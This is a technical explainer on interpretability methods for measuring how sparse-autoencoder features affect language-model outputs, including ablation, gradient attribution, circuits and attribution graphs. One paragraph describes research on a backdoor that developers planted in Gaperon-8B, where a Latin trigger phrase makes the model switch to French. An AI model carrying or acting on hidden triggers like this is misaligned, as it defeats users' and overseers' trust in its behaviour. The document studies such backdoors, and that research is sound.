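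This may explain a concern raised in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). When the researchers gradually replaced GPT-2's activations with artificial ones, the divergence stayed nearly flat at first and then rose steeply. They suggest that the divergence itself, or the softmax, may have produced part of that shape. Researchers have not settled on whether to use KL divergence or contrasts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, takes a pruning method designed around KL divergence and also trains it on a logit difference, to compare it more fairly with other methods.

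### French against English

The natural quantity for a language feature is a contrast between two groups of tokens. Let $F$ be a set of French tokens and $E$ a set of English ones. One version is

$$G = \log \sum_{j \in F} e^{z_j} - \log \sum_{j \in E} e^{z_j} = \log \frac{P(F)}{P(E)}$$

where $P(F)$ is the total probability of the French tokens. This is 2 in the toy model. Removing the French feature reduces it to 0, and removing the "large" feature leaves it at 2. It doesn't saturate as long as the feature raises the whole group evenly, since a feature that adds 6 to every French logit adds 6 to $G$ however likely French already is.

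Grouping also helps to interpret the log-probability of a single word, which splits exactly into two terms:

$$\log p(\text{grand}) = \log P(F) + \log p(\text{grand} \mid F)$$

The first term covers the choice of language, and the second covers the choice of word within it. The French feature contributes 0.57, all to the first term, and the "large" feature contributes 0.64, all to the second. Features in real models will rarely divide this neatly, but the split still shows how much of a feature's effect on "grand" comes from its effect on French in general.

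*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler grouped contrast to study a real switch from English to French. The model, Gaperon-8B, has a trigger that its developers planted during training. When a three-word Latin phrase follows English text, the model continues in French. The researchers took the mean logit of a set of French tokens minus the mean logit of a set of English tokens, at the last position of the prompt. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with the trigger's tokens scrambled and −0.7 with no trigger. The measure separates the conditions well, although the paper doesn't list the tokens in either set. It doesn't assess whether the French makes sense, since any French continuation counts.

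A difference of means is easy to divide among components because it is a linear function of the logits, but it gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. Suppose the French set has 1,000 tokens and a feature raises only the logit of "grand", by 2. The French mean rises by 0.002, but if "grand" has nearly all the French probability, $G$ rises by almost 2. A feature that raised the other 999 logits and left "grand" unchanged would change the mean a lot but the likely output very little. $G$ is therefore the better guide to which language the model will write, but reporting both takes almost no extra work.

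Kulumba and colleagues express their measure as a percentage. They run the model with the trigger corrupted, restore one component's activation from the normal run, and calculate what share of the lost French–English difference comes back. The percentage depends on how they corrupt the trigger. Replacing it with random noise gave a median difference of −0.9, while replacing it with common English words gave −2.4. The lost difference is therefore 6.4 logits with noise and 7.9 with words, so a component that restored 4 logits would score 63% or 51%. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points from layer 7 onwards, but at layer 3 they gave 1% and 47%. That difference is too large to come from the change of scale, and Kulumba and colleagues attribute it to the noise disrupting the attention heads that attend to the trigger. The change in logits is therefore worth reporting along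 with any percentage.

### Directions taken from the answers themselves

All the contrasts so far compare tokens in the final output. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, build a contrast from the model's activations instead. They run each of two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model with no prompt around it, and subtract one final-layer activation from the other:

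$$\Delta r = r_{\text{Paris}} - r_{\text{Rome}}$$

They then run two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record the difference in each component's output. A component's score is the part of that difference that lies along $\Delta r$. The scores can be computed without gradients or ablation, and they add up across components.

Saurez and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with those from two gradient methods by measuring how far each circuit's behavior departs from the full model's. On the task of choosing between names, their circuit for GPT-2 Small scored 0.06 and both gradient methods scored 0.03, where lower is better. For Llama 3.2-1B, their circuit scored 0.02 and the gradient methods scored 0.02 and 0.01. The directions therefore carry much of the same information, though they usually do a little worse than the better gradient method.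 The method's basic scores also measure only direct contributions, and the extension to indirect ones ignores normalization and every position except the last.

The paper suggests using the same approach for languages by deriving directions from instructions, but its detailed results are for emotions. Saurez and colleagues mention that steering can disrupt factual recall when the languages are distant. Single answer tokens are also difficult to use because a word like "grand" could be English, so the direction from "big" to "grand" might have little to do with French. "Dog" and "chien" would be a safer pair, and averaging over many pairs would be safer still.

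### Ambiguous tokens, split words and synonyms

Leaving ambiguous words out of a grouped contrast can give misleading results if it unbalances the groups. Suppose a researcher drops "grand" from the French set in the toy model because it is also an English word, but keeps "big" in the English set. $G$ falls from 2 to −1.05, which suggests that the model prefers English on a prompt where it will almost certainly answer "grand". The French feature still contributes 2, as it should. But the "large" feature, which represents a meaning, now looks like a feature for English. It contributes −2.4 because it raises "big" and the French set no longer contains a word that it raises.

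To prevent this, each French token in the set should have an English counterpart with the same meaning, and a pair should be removed if either token is ambiguous. When the correct answer itself is ambiguous, choosing a different prompt is simplest.

Many words are split into several tokens. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose Gemma 2B partly because its large vocabulary gives many non-English words their own token, and they removed Spanish words that the tokenizer still split. Using only single-token words keeps the arithmetic simple but limits the test to fairly common words.

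One alternative is to use only the first piece of the word, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) does. For Llama-2 and Phi-2, the first piece was sometimes an empty string caused by the space before the word, so the study used the second piece in those cases. The first piece may also be shared with other words. If a tokenizer splits "grenouille" (frog) into "gren" and "ouille", then raising the score of "gren" also helps "grenade". The study's gradient methods explain the raw logit, while its erasure method explains the probability, so a difference between their results could come from either the method or the quantity being explained.

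The other alternative is to add up the log-probabilities of all the pieces, each given the ones before it, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does for whole outputs. This measures the full word, but comparing words of different lengths is then less simple than comparing logits. If "frog" is a single token, the contrast is

$$\log p(\text{gren}) + \log p(\text{ouille} \mid \text{gren}) - \log p(\text{frog})$$

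The softmax denominators cancel between "gren" and "frog" because they compete at the same position. The term for "ouille" has its own denominator, so it can saturate, unlike the rest of the contrast. It will often be close to zero because "ouille" is nearly certain after "gren". Most of the choice between French and English happens at the first piece, so a French feature that stays active on the second may show almost no contribution there. It is best to report the contribution for each piece separately before adding them.

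Synonyms cause a different error. French also has "gros" for "big". Suppose we add it to the toy vocabulary with the same logit as "grand", so that each has a probability of 0.46. A feature that raises the logit of "gros" by 1 lowers the probability of "grand" to 0.26, so anyone tracking only "grand" would conclude that the feature harms the translation. But the probability of a correct French answer rises from 0.91 to 0.95. Adding the probabilities of all acceptable answers before taking the logarithm fixes this, provided someone writes the list of answers before seeing which features it favors.

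## Estimating a feature's effect by removing it or by gradients

The most direct way to measure a feature's total effect on a chosen output, such as the score of French tokens relative to English ones, is to run the model with and without the feature. This takes at least one extra run per feature, so when there are thousands of features to check, researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients and then confirm the largest ones by removing those features. Shared features complicate both methods because they are always active within a task and often depend on other features or duplicate them.

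### Removing one feature

A full ablation has six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt as far as the dictionary's layer and record the activation $x$ at each token.
2. Encode $x$ into feature activations, decode them again and record the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$.
3. Change one activation, $a_i$, to a new value $r$ and leave the others alone.
4. Decode the edited activations and add $\varepsilon$ back.
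5. Run the remaining layers on the result.
6. Compare the output with that of the original run.

The decoder is linear, so the whole edit comes down to

$$x' = x + (r - a_i)\,d_i$$

The error has dropped out of the formula, so a researcher who edits $x$ this way keeps $\varepsilon$ without having to compute it.

The result depends on where in the prompt the researcher removes the feature. A French feature might be active on the word "French" in the instruction and again at the last token, where the model predicts the answer. Removing it only at the last token misses anything that later attention layers collect from the word "French". Guo and colleagues capture both effects by removing features at every position except the first.

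Many studies instead remove a feature only at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAE dictionaries from the same starting point to see how well this works for comparing them. On Gemma-2-2B, a feature's most active token was the same in any two dictionaries only 13.9% of the time. Differences between dictionaries in how individual features ranked made up 7.6% of the variance in measured effects, but this fell to about zero when Noël measured all six at the same tokens. For single-word translation, the last token of the prompt is an obvious choice of fixed token.

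### What to put in the feature's place

A shared feature's measured effect depends heavily on the replacement value $r$. Suppose the French feature has an average activation of 5 on prompts for French output and 0 on prompts for German output. On the prompt under study, its activation is 5.2, and each unit adds 0.4 to the score of French relative to English.

| Replacement | New activation | Change in score | What the change measures |
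|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.08 | Everything the feature contributes on this prompt |
| Mean over French prompts | 5 | −0.08 | How this prompt differs from the usual French prompt |
| Mean over an equal mix of French and German prompts | 2.5 | −1.08 | The effect of a French request compared with an average request |
| Value from another French prompt | 4.9 | −0.12 | The difference between two French prompts |
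| Value from the same prompt asking for German | 0 | −2.08 | The part of the language request that acts through this feature |
| Steering up by 5 | 10.2 | +2.00 | What more of the feature would do |

Mean ablation over the task misses the French feature almost completely, so it works well for finding the features that select "grand" over "chien" but poorly for finding out why the answer is French. Resampling from other prompts in the same task has the same limitation. To study the French feature, it is better to replace its value with zero or with values from prompts that ask for another language.

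Setting a component to zero is often criticized because zero isn't a normal value for most neurons. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, argue that SAE features are different, since a feature is nonzero only when it moves the activation away from its mean. This is reasonable for a feature that is inactive on most text, but zero can still be an unusual value for a particular task. If a feature for French is active in every prompt that asks for French, removing it produces a request for French without the usual internal signal, and later layers may behave abnormally. Replacing the feature's value with its value on a German prompt doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the other features still come from the French prompt.

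*Directional ablation* removes everything in $x$ that lies along the feature's direction. For a direction of length 1, the edit is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d_i)\,d_i$$

The dot product $x \cdot d_i$ usually differs from $a_i$, because other features, the constant vector $b$ and the error also have components along $d_i$. If the dot product is 7 in the example above, directional ablation lowers the score by 2.8, but only 2.08 of that is due to the French feature. The other 0.72 might come from a Spanish feature with a similar direction. Directional ablation therefore shows whether later layers use this direction, regardless of which features write to it.

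Steering adds a fixed amount of the feature whether or not it is already active, so it can also test whether the feature produces French when the prompt contains no request for it. However, someone has to choose the amount. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because ablation has no strength to tune.

### Controls that match in frequency and strength

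Removing almost any active feature changes the output a little, so an ablation needs a comparison. Features picked at random from the dictionary make a poor comparison because most of them are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Any feature that is always active will look important next to them.

The control should be active about as often and as strongly as the feature under study. For example, if feature directions have length 1, removing a feature that is active on 40 tokens with strength 5 makes a total edit of length $5\sqrt{40}$, or about 32. Removing an equally strong feature that is active on one token makes an edit of length 5. KL divergence widens the gap because it makes small effects look even smaller. In one of Noël's comparisons, dividing the results by the size of the edit reversed which group of features seemed to matter more.

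*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines how Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself while researchers steer it off course. Removing 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of this behavior from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing 26 random features with similar frequencies and average strengths gave a rate of 4.2%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The original 26 features therefore had a small effect that removing similarly active random features did not reproduce.

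In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used a weaker control. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. Its accuracy on a balanced test set was 61.9%. Removing 55 features that they judged irrelevant to profession, mostly about gender, raised accuracy to 88.5%, while removing 55 random features left it at 61.8%. The improvement is convincing even without the control, because damage alone is unlikely to make a classifier more accurate. The control adds little because the random features were matched to the removed ones only in number.

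Controls of equal size can still differ in their side effects. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered against a group of three features and got placeholder text in 7 of 72 responses. Steering against five unrelated groups, chosen so that their summed directions had about the same length, produced no placeholder text in 360 responses. But it produced degenerate text in 8% to 54% of responses, compared with 4% for the original group, so counting damaged outputs would have identified the wrong features.

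For a French feature, good controls would be features that are active on the same translation prompts but are not specific to any language. Some of these will affect the output for other reasons, such as a feature for the instruction to translate, so testing a dozen and reporting the spread of their effects is better than relying on one.

### Estimating many effects from one gradient

*Attribution patching* replaces the extra runs with a linear estimate. If $m$ is the quantity to explain, the estimated contribution of feature $i$, compared with the reference value $r$, is

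$$(a_i - r)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} = \nabla_x m \cdot d_i$$

Removing a feature means setting $r$ to zero, so the estimate is the feature's activation times its gradient. A single backward pass gives $\nabla_x m$, and one dot product per feature then gives that feature's gradient. When the reference values come from another prompt, the method of Marks and colleagues needs two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all features together.

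The estimate is exact when $m$ changes linearly with the feature, as the score of French against English does in the four-token toy model. It can be far off when $m$ saturates, as with the log-probability of "grand", where the French feature's gradient gave 0.24 and its removal 0.57. The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over $N$ points between the reference value and the actual one:

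$$(a_i - r)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\,r + \frac{k}{N}(a_i - r)}$$

Marks and colleagues use ten points, which gives 0.60 in the toy model. They checked both estimates against real interventions on 30 inputs in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. The plain estimate was usually accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Averaging improved it considerably.

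Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a cheaper correction. If $\delta$ is the change to a component and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ with respect to it, then the largest part of the error is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Computing this correction for a component takes one additional backward pass. Dividing the correction's size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the toy model, the French feature's score is 0.88, so its original estimate may be unreliable. The correction raises the feature's estimated contribution from 0.24 to 0.45, and taking the correction in two half-steps raises it to 0.54.

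The error comes mainly from how later layers respond to the change. When Zhang and Wang instead corrected for the curvature of the edited neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method with five steps cut the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size. They suggest scoring every component with the plain estimate and correcting only those with poor reliability scores. They didn't test the method on SAE features.

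### Gradients compared with regression

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo and colleagues tested whether the gradient method, though only approximate, does better than statistics on activations, which need no gradients. They used one dictionary each for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and addition but not translation. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755.

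For each feature, two predictions were computed of how an intervention would change the log-probability of the correct answer. The first was a regression coefficient, the slope of the log-probability against the projection of the last token's activation onto the feature's direction, fitted among prompts with the same answer and length. The second was the attribution, the average effect that the gradient predicts.

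A regression can attribute an effect to a feature that only varies along with the cause. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates always have the same value, but only one affects the output. The regression slope for the other coordinate is 1, although steering it does nothing. They prove that the full gap between the two predictions has three sources: this confusion between coordinates, the difference between a slope fitted across prompts and the model's average gradient, and any tendency for the size of an edit to vary with the model's sensitivity to it.

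The effects of shared features are particularly hard to estimate by regression. Among prompts that all ask for French, the French feature's activation barely changes, so the regression has almost no variation to fit. Adding prompts in other languages makes the activation vary, but everything else that depends on the target language then varies too.

For each task, Guo and colleagues steered the ten features with the largest coefficients by a quarter of a standard deviation. The coefficients were typically about 130 to 400 times as large as the real effects, depending on the model, and 21% to 50% of them had the wrong sign. The attribution had the right sign in all 380 cases, and its size was typically right to within 0.1%.

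That near-perfect result was to be expected, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is accurate for such small changes. Some of the wrong signs among the coefficients reflect noise. Among the 80 cases where both predictions clearly differed from zero, 22 had opposite signs.

Larger steps are a better test of gradient attribution. Guo and colleagues took features selected by a statistical method and steered each by its maximum activation. The attribution had the right sign for 95% to 98% of them, compared with 65% to 83% for the coefficients. The real effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of the features. That share rose to between 65% and 74% at five times the maximum activation, so gradients predict the effects of heavy steering poorly.

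They also removed features one at a time. Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression range is low largely because the regression used only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive there, and this counted as a mistake. A regression on averages over the whole prompt avoided this problem, but its sign still disagreed with the attribution for 16% to 54% of features. The gradient predictions had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the actual changes in GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. For Gemma, then, gradients are good for finding candidate features, but measuring the size of an effect requires ablation.

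### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues use these estimates to find a *circuit*, a small part of the model that accounts for a behavior. They treat each feature and each SAE error at each token position as a separate node. They estimate each node's effect with integrated gradients, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the nodes whose average is above a threshold. They use a similar calculation to find the connections between nodes.

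Their main test is subject–verb agreement, as in "The boys near the teacher have". They pair each prompt with one whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse, and explain the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. Some of the nodes they find are features that promote plural verbs in general, much as a French feature promotes French words.

To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set all nodes outside it to their average values and compute its *faithfulness*:

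$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average result for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the result when every node has its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's performance. About 100 feature nodes explained more than half of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half took roughly 1,500 and 50,000 neurons, respectively. Removing only a few of the feature nodes eliminated the behavior.

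The comparison with neurons somewhat favors the features, because an error node is a whole vector and can hold far more information than a single neuron. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because features in early layers mostly respond to specific words that may not appear in the test prompts. The circuits they describe in detail, for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", are much smaller, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and each has a faithfulness of 0.21.

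Faithfulness can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage of a whole. Hanna and Mueller built circuits for sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "After the politician signed the bill was…". A 155-feature circuit for one kind of sentence scored 0.20, and a 65-feature one for another kind scored 3.48. The second circuit probably scored so high because it left out features that push the other way, which made its preference much stronger than the full model's.

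A circuit can also score 1 without containing the shared features that the behavior depends on. If every prompt asks for French, setting the French feature to its average leaves it fully on. Even the empty circuit then makes French much more likely than other languages, so leaving the feature out doesn't lower the score. The search also misses the feature if it compares two French prompts, because the feature's activation is nearly the same on both. Mixing target languages in the data solves both problems.

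### Why single effects need not add up

Suppose a unit in a later layer promotes "grand" when the output should be French and the meaning is "large". Let $l$ be the activation of the language feature and $c$ that of the concept feature. The unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(l + c - 1)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With $l = c = 1$, the output is 1. Removing either feature gives $\text{ReLU}(0) = 0$, so each has an effect of 1. The two effects sum to 2, although there was only 1 to explain.

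Now suppose the dictionary has two French features, $l_1$ and $l_2$, and a later unit computes

$$\min(1,\; l_1 + l_2)$$

When both features are at 1, the output is 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so the estimated effect of each feature is zero. Removing both changes the output to 0.

| Quantity | Both needed: $\text{ReLU}(l + c - 1)$ | Either is enough: $\min(1, l_1 + l_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
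| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing either one | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, each feature | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients split the credit between the two features only if both change together. In that case, $l = c = t$, and $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The unit computes $\text{ReLU}(2t - 1)$, so the gradient for each feature is 0 during the first half and 1 during the second. Each gradient averages 0.5, and the two contributions sum to the output. For the redundant pair, the gradient is 1 during the first half and 0 during the second, so the average is also 0.5.

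If only $l$ moves while $c$ stays at 1, the gradient is 1 throughout, and the method reproduces the ablation effect of 1. "Integrated gradients" can therefore mean moving one feature alone or several together, and a paper should state which features it moved. Marks and colleagues state that the computation required grows with the number of steps and layers but not with the number of features, which implies that they move all the features of a layer together.

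*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Applied to features, the method switches them on one at a time, records how much the output changes when feature $i$ comes on, and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \left[ v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi) \right]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is an order of the $n$ features, $B_\pi$ is the set of features already on when feature $i$'s turn comes, and $v$ gives the output when only the features in a given set are on. In the first example, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the later of the two features comes on, so each gets $\frac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = 0.5$. In the redundant example, the earlier feature gets the credit, and each feature's average is again 0.5.

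Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree. If the unit computed $\text{ReLU}(2l + c - 2)$, the output would be 1 with both features on and 0 if either was off. Shapley values would be 0.5 each, because they consider only whether features are on or off. Integrated gradients would give the language feature 2/3 and the concept feature 1/3, in proportion to their weights. Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation, as 20 features have more than a million possible subsets, so in practice researchers average over a sample of feature orders.

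Both methods produce contributions that add up to the total effect, but they give the same answer whether the output requires both features or either one is enough. This matters for interventions because removing one French feature would stop the output in the first case and have no effect in the second. Ablation can distinguish the cases, since the sum of the two single effects minus the joint effect is +1 when both features are needed and −1 when either is enough.

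### When to remove features together

A single ablation is enough to show that the model needs a feature, given everything else that is active. In the "grand" example, removing each feature alone shows that the model needs both. Finding no effect is much less informative, because another feature may have compensated for the one removed. Before concluding that a model doesn't use any French feature, a researcher should remove all the plausible ones at once.

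Joint ablation is most useful when several features have similar directions or descriptions and are active on the same prompts. It also makes sense when removing a feature does little even though steering with it produces French. Duplicate features are likely because one dictionary may split what another represents as a single feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, which works with images, therefore tries to reproduce the removal of one feature by removing up to eight features from another dictionary.

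Redundancy may also differ between families of dictionaries. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed features specific to one word. This significantly lowered the word's logit in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, counting each combination of model and dictionary separately. With dictionaries from the LlamaScope collection, however, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. Cho and colleagues interpret this as redundancy among features, although features that had little influence to begin with would produce much the same result.

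Summing attribution-patching estimates can't replace joint ablation, because the sum ignores interactions between components. Zhang and Wang show that changing two components together adds terms of the form $\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, which single-component estimates leave out. In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B had to name the most widely spoken language in Italy. The summed gradients predicted that removing two different sets of ten features would raise the answer's standardized log-probability by 0.18 and 0.32, but it fell by 0.14 and 0.07. The predictions were close for the two features that Guo and colleagues also removed individually. Interactions may not be the only cause of the error, since removing ten features is also a larger edit than removing one. Across all tasks, interactions accounted for most of the prediction error in only one of the four models.

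The choice of measure can also make features appear to interact. In the four-token toy model, removing the French feature lowers the probability of "grand" by 0.36 and removing the "large" feature lowers it by 0.40, but removing both lowers it by only 0.59. The two features don't interact in that model, since their contributions to the logit add exactly. It is therefore best to test for interactions with logit contrasts.

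A group of features also needs a control of the right size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds one by adding other features in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the group under study. Matching the number of features isn't enough, because contributions that point in similar directions reinforce each other. For example, four French features with identical directions and a strength of 5 each make an edit of length 20, while four unrelated features of the same strength at right angles to each other make an edit of length 10.

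## Tracing a feature's effect through later layers with attribution graphs

Ablation measures how much a feature changes the output, but not by what route. If removing a French feature lowers the logit of "grand", the feature may have raised French tokens directly, or it may have activated a later feature that promotes "grand". An *attribution graph* maps these routes for a single prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues published the most widely used version in March 2025. Its standard importance score doesn't distinguish a feature for French from a feature for a meaning, but the graph contains enough information to separate them.

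### A copy of the model with simpler parts

Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, to reproduce the outputs of all of a model's MLP layers at once. A feature in layer $k$ reads the residual stream at that layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each. The reconstructed output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i a_i^{k}\, d_i^{k \to \ell}$$

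where $a_i^{k}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $k$ and $d_i^{k \to \ell}$ is what it writes to layer $\ell$. Their largest CLT for a small 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with about 235 active.

Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT represented all of them with features in layer 1. Combining steps this way makes graphs easier to read, but it can hide real steps. The per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph couldn't show. If ten layers amplify a French signal, for example, a CLT might represent it as one early feature, and the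 graph wouldn't show where the amplification happens.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the small model with the CLT, its top next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. Still, a copy that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any particular output. For each prompt they therefore build a *local replacement model*, in three steps:

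1. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT.
2. Fix the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at the values they had when the original model read this prompt.
3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's version.

The resulting model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. They could still respond differently when someone changes a feature.

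### What an edge measures

In the local replacement model, the only nonlinear step left is the one that decides whether a feature switches on. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is therefore a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ sums all the linear paths between the two. These paths can run along the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads, but not through another feature. Written out, the weight is

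$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that activates the target, and the matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how a change in the source's output affects the target's input when all nonlinearities are held constant. One backward pass gives all the edges into a single target.

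Suppose a French feature has an activation of 5 on the word "French" in the prompt, and a "say 'grand'" feature is active on the last token. One attention head connects the two tokens, with an attention weight of 0.4. After passing through the head, the French feature's direction has a dot product of 0.6 with the input direction of the "say 'grand'" feature. The weight between the two features is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, and the edge is the French feature's activation times this weight, $5 \times 0.24 = 1.2$.

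A feature's incoming edges add up to its input. If the French feature contributes 1.2 to the "say 'grand'" feature, a "large" feature contributes 1.8, and everything else contributes −1, the input is 2. A CLT feature's activation equals its input when the input is above a learned threshold, and is zero otherwise. If the threshold is 1, removing the French feature lowers the input to 0.8 and switches the "say 'grand'" feature off. Its activation falls by 2, although the edge was 1.2. So an edge is an exact share of the feature's input on this prompt, but it doesn't always predict the effect of removing the source feature.

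### Output nodes and influence scores

The graph ends in output nodes, which stand for likely next tokens. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program for building these graphs. By default, the program includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this program and subtracts the average unembedding vector from the token's own, so each edge into an output node measures an effect on the token's logit relative to the mean logit. If a feature shifts the logits of all French words and no others, most of that shift remains after the subtraction.

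A graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes with an *influence score*. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then $A^2$ contains the influence of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total over all paths is

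$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if the French feature supplies 40% of the input to "say 'grand'", and "say 'grand'" supplies half the input to the token "grand", this path adds $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ to the French feature's influence on "grand". A node's overall score is its average influence on the output nodes, weighted by their probabilities.

To prune the graph, the program uses the same scores to keep the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then removes the weaker edges among them. Ameisen and colleagues keep edges accounting for about 98% of the remaining influence, while *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 95%. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55. The completeness score, the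 share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

### Why a French feature and a "large" feature can score alike

Both the absolute values and the averaging hide the difference between language and meaning. Take the four-token model again, but let the two features be equally strong, so that the French feature adds 2 to "grand" and "chien" and the "large" feature adds 2 to "grand" and "big". Each feature raises the mean logit by 1, which the output nodes subtract. Three tokens are enough to cover 95% of the probability:

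| Output node | Probability | Edge from French feature | Edge from "large" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| grand | 0.776 | +1 | +1 |
| big | 0.105 | −1 | +1 |
| chien | 0.105 | +1 | −1 |

Without the signs, each feature supplies half the input to every output node, so both have an influence score of 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, but in this example that also gives both features a score of 0.5.

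A graph for "grand" alone doesn't separate the features either, since both have an edge of +1. Comparing the signed edges in the graphs for "grand" and "big" does separate them. The French feature has a positive edge to "grand" and a negative edge to "big", while the "large" feature has positive edges to both.

Making the contrast itself the target is usually simpler, and circuit-tracer allows this because it accepts any function of the logits as a target. With "grand" minus "big" as the target, the French feature's edge is +2 and the "large" feature's is 0, so their influence scores are 1 and 0. With "grand" minus "chien", the scores are reversed.

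A contrast fixes the last step of the graph but not the earlier ones. Suppose the "large" feature acts only through two later features, "say 'grand'" and "say 'big'", and raises both equally. In the contrast between the two words, the later features have edges of +1 and −1. If the "large" feature supplies 60% of the input to each, its influence score is 0.6, although its two effects on the contrast cancel exactly. A signed calculation gives the right answer:

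$$T_s = a_s \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{\text{steps}} w$$

$T_s$ multiplies the weights along each path from the feature to the target and adds the products, keeping their signs. In the local replacement model, it equals the feature's total effect on the target, provided that removing the feature doesn't push any later feature across its threshold. For shared features, $T_s$ summarizes the effect better than the influence score, which is more useful for deciding which nodes to look at.

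Hanna and Ameisen found a real case of this problem in the choice between "a" and "an". They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Their graphs contained features for the planned word "accountant", which activated features promoting "an". When the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an", more of the influence passed through the planning features than when it failed, but the share was never large. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest passes through features that detect the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an".

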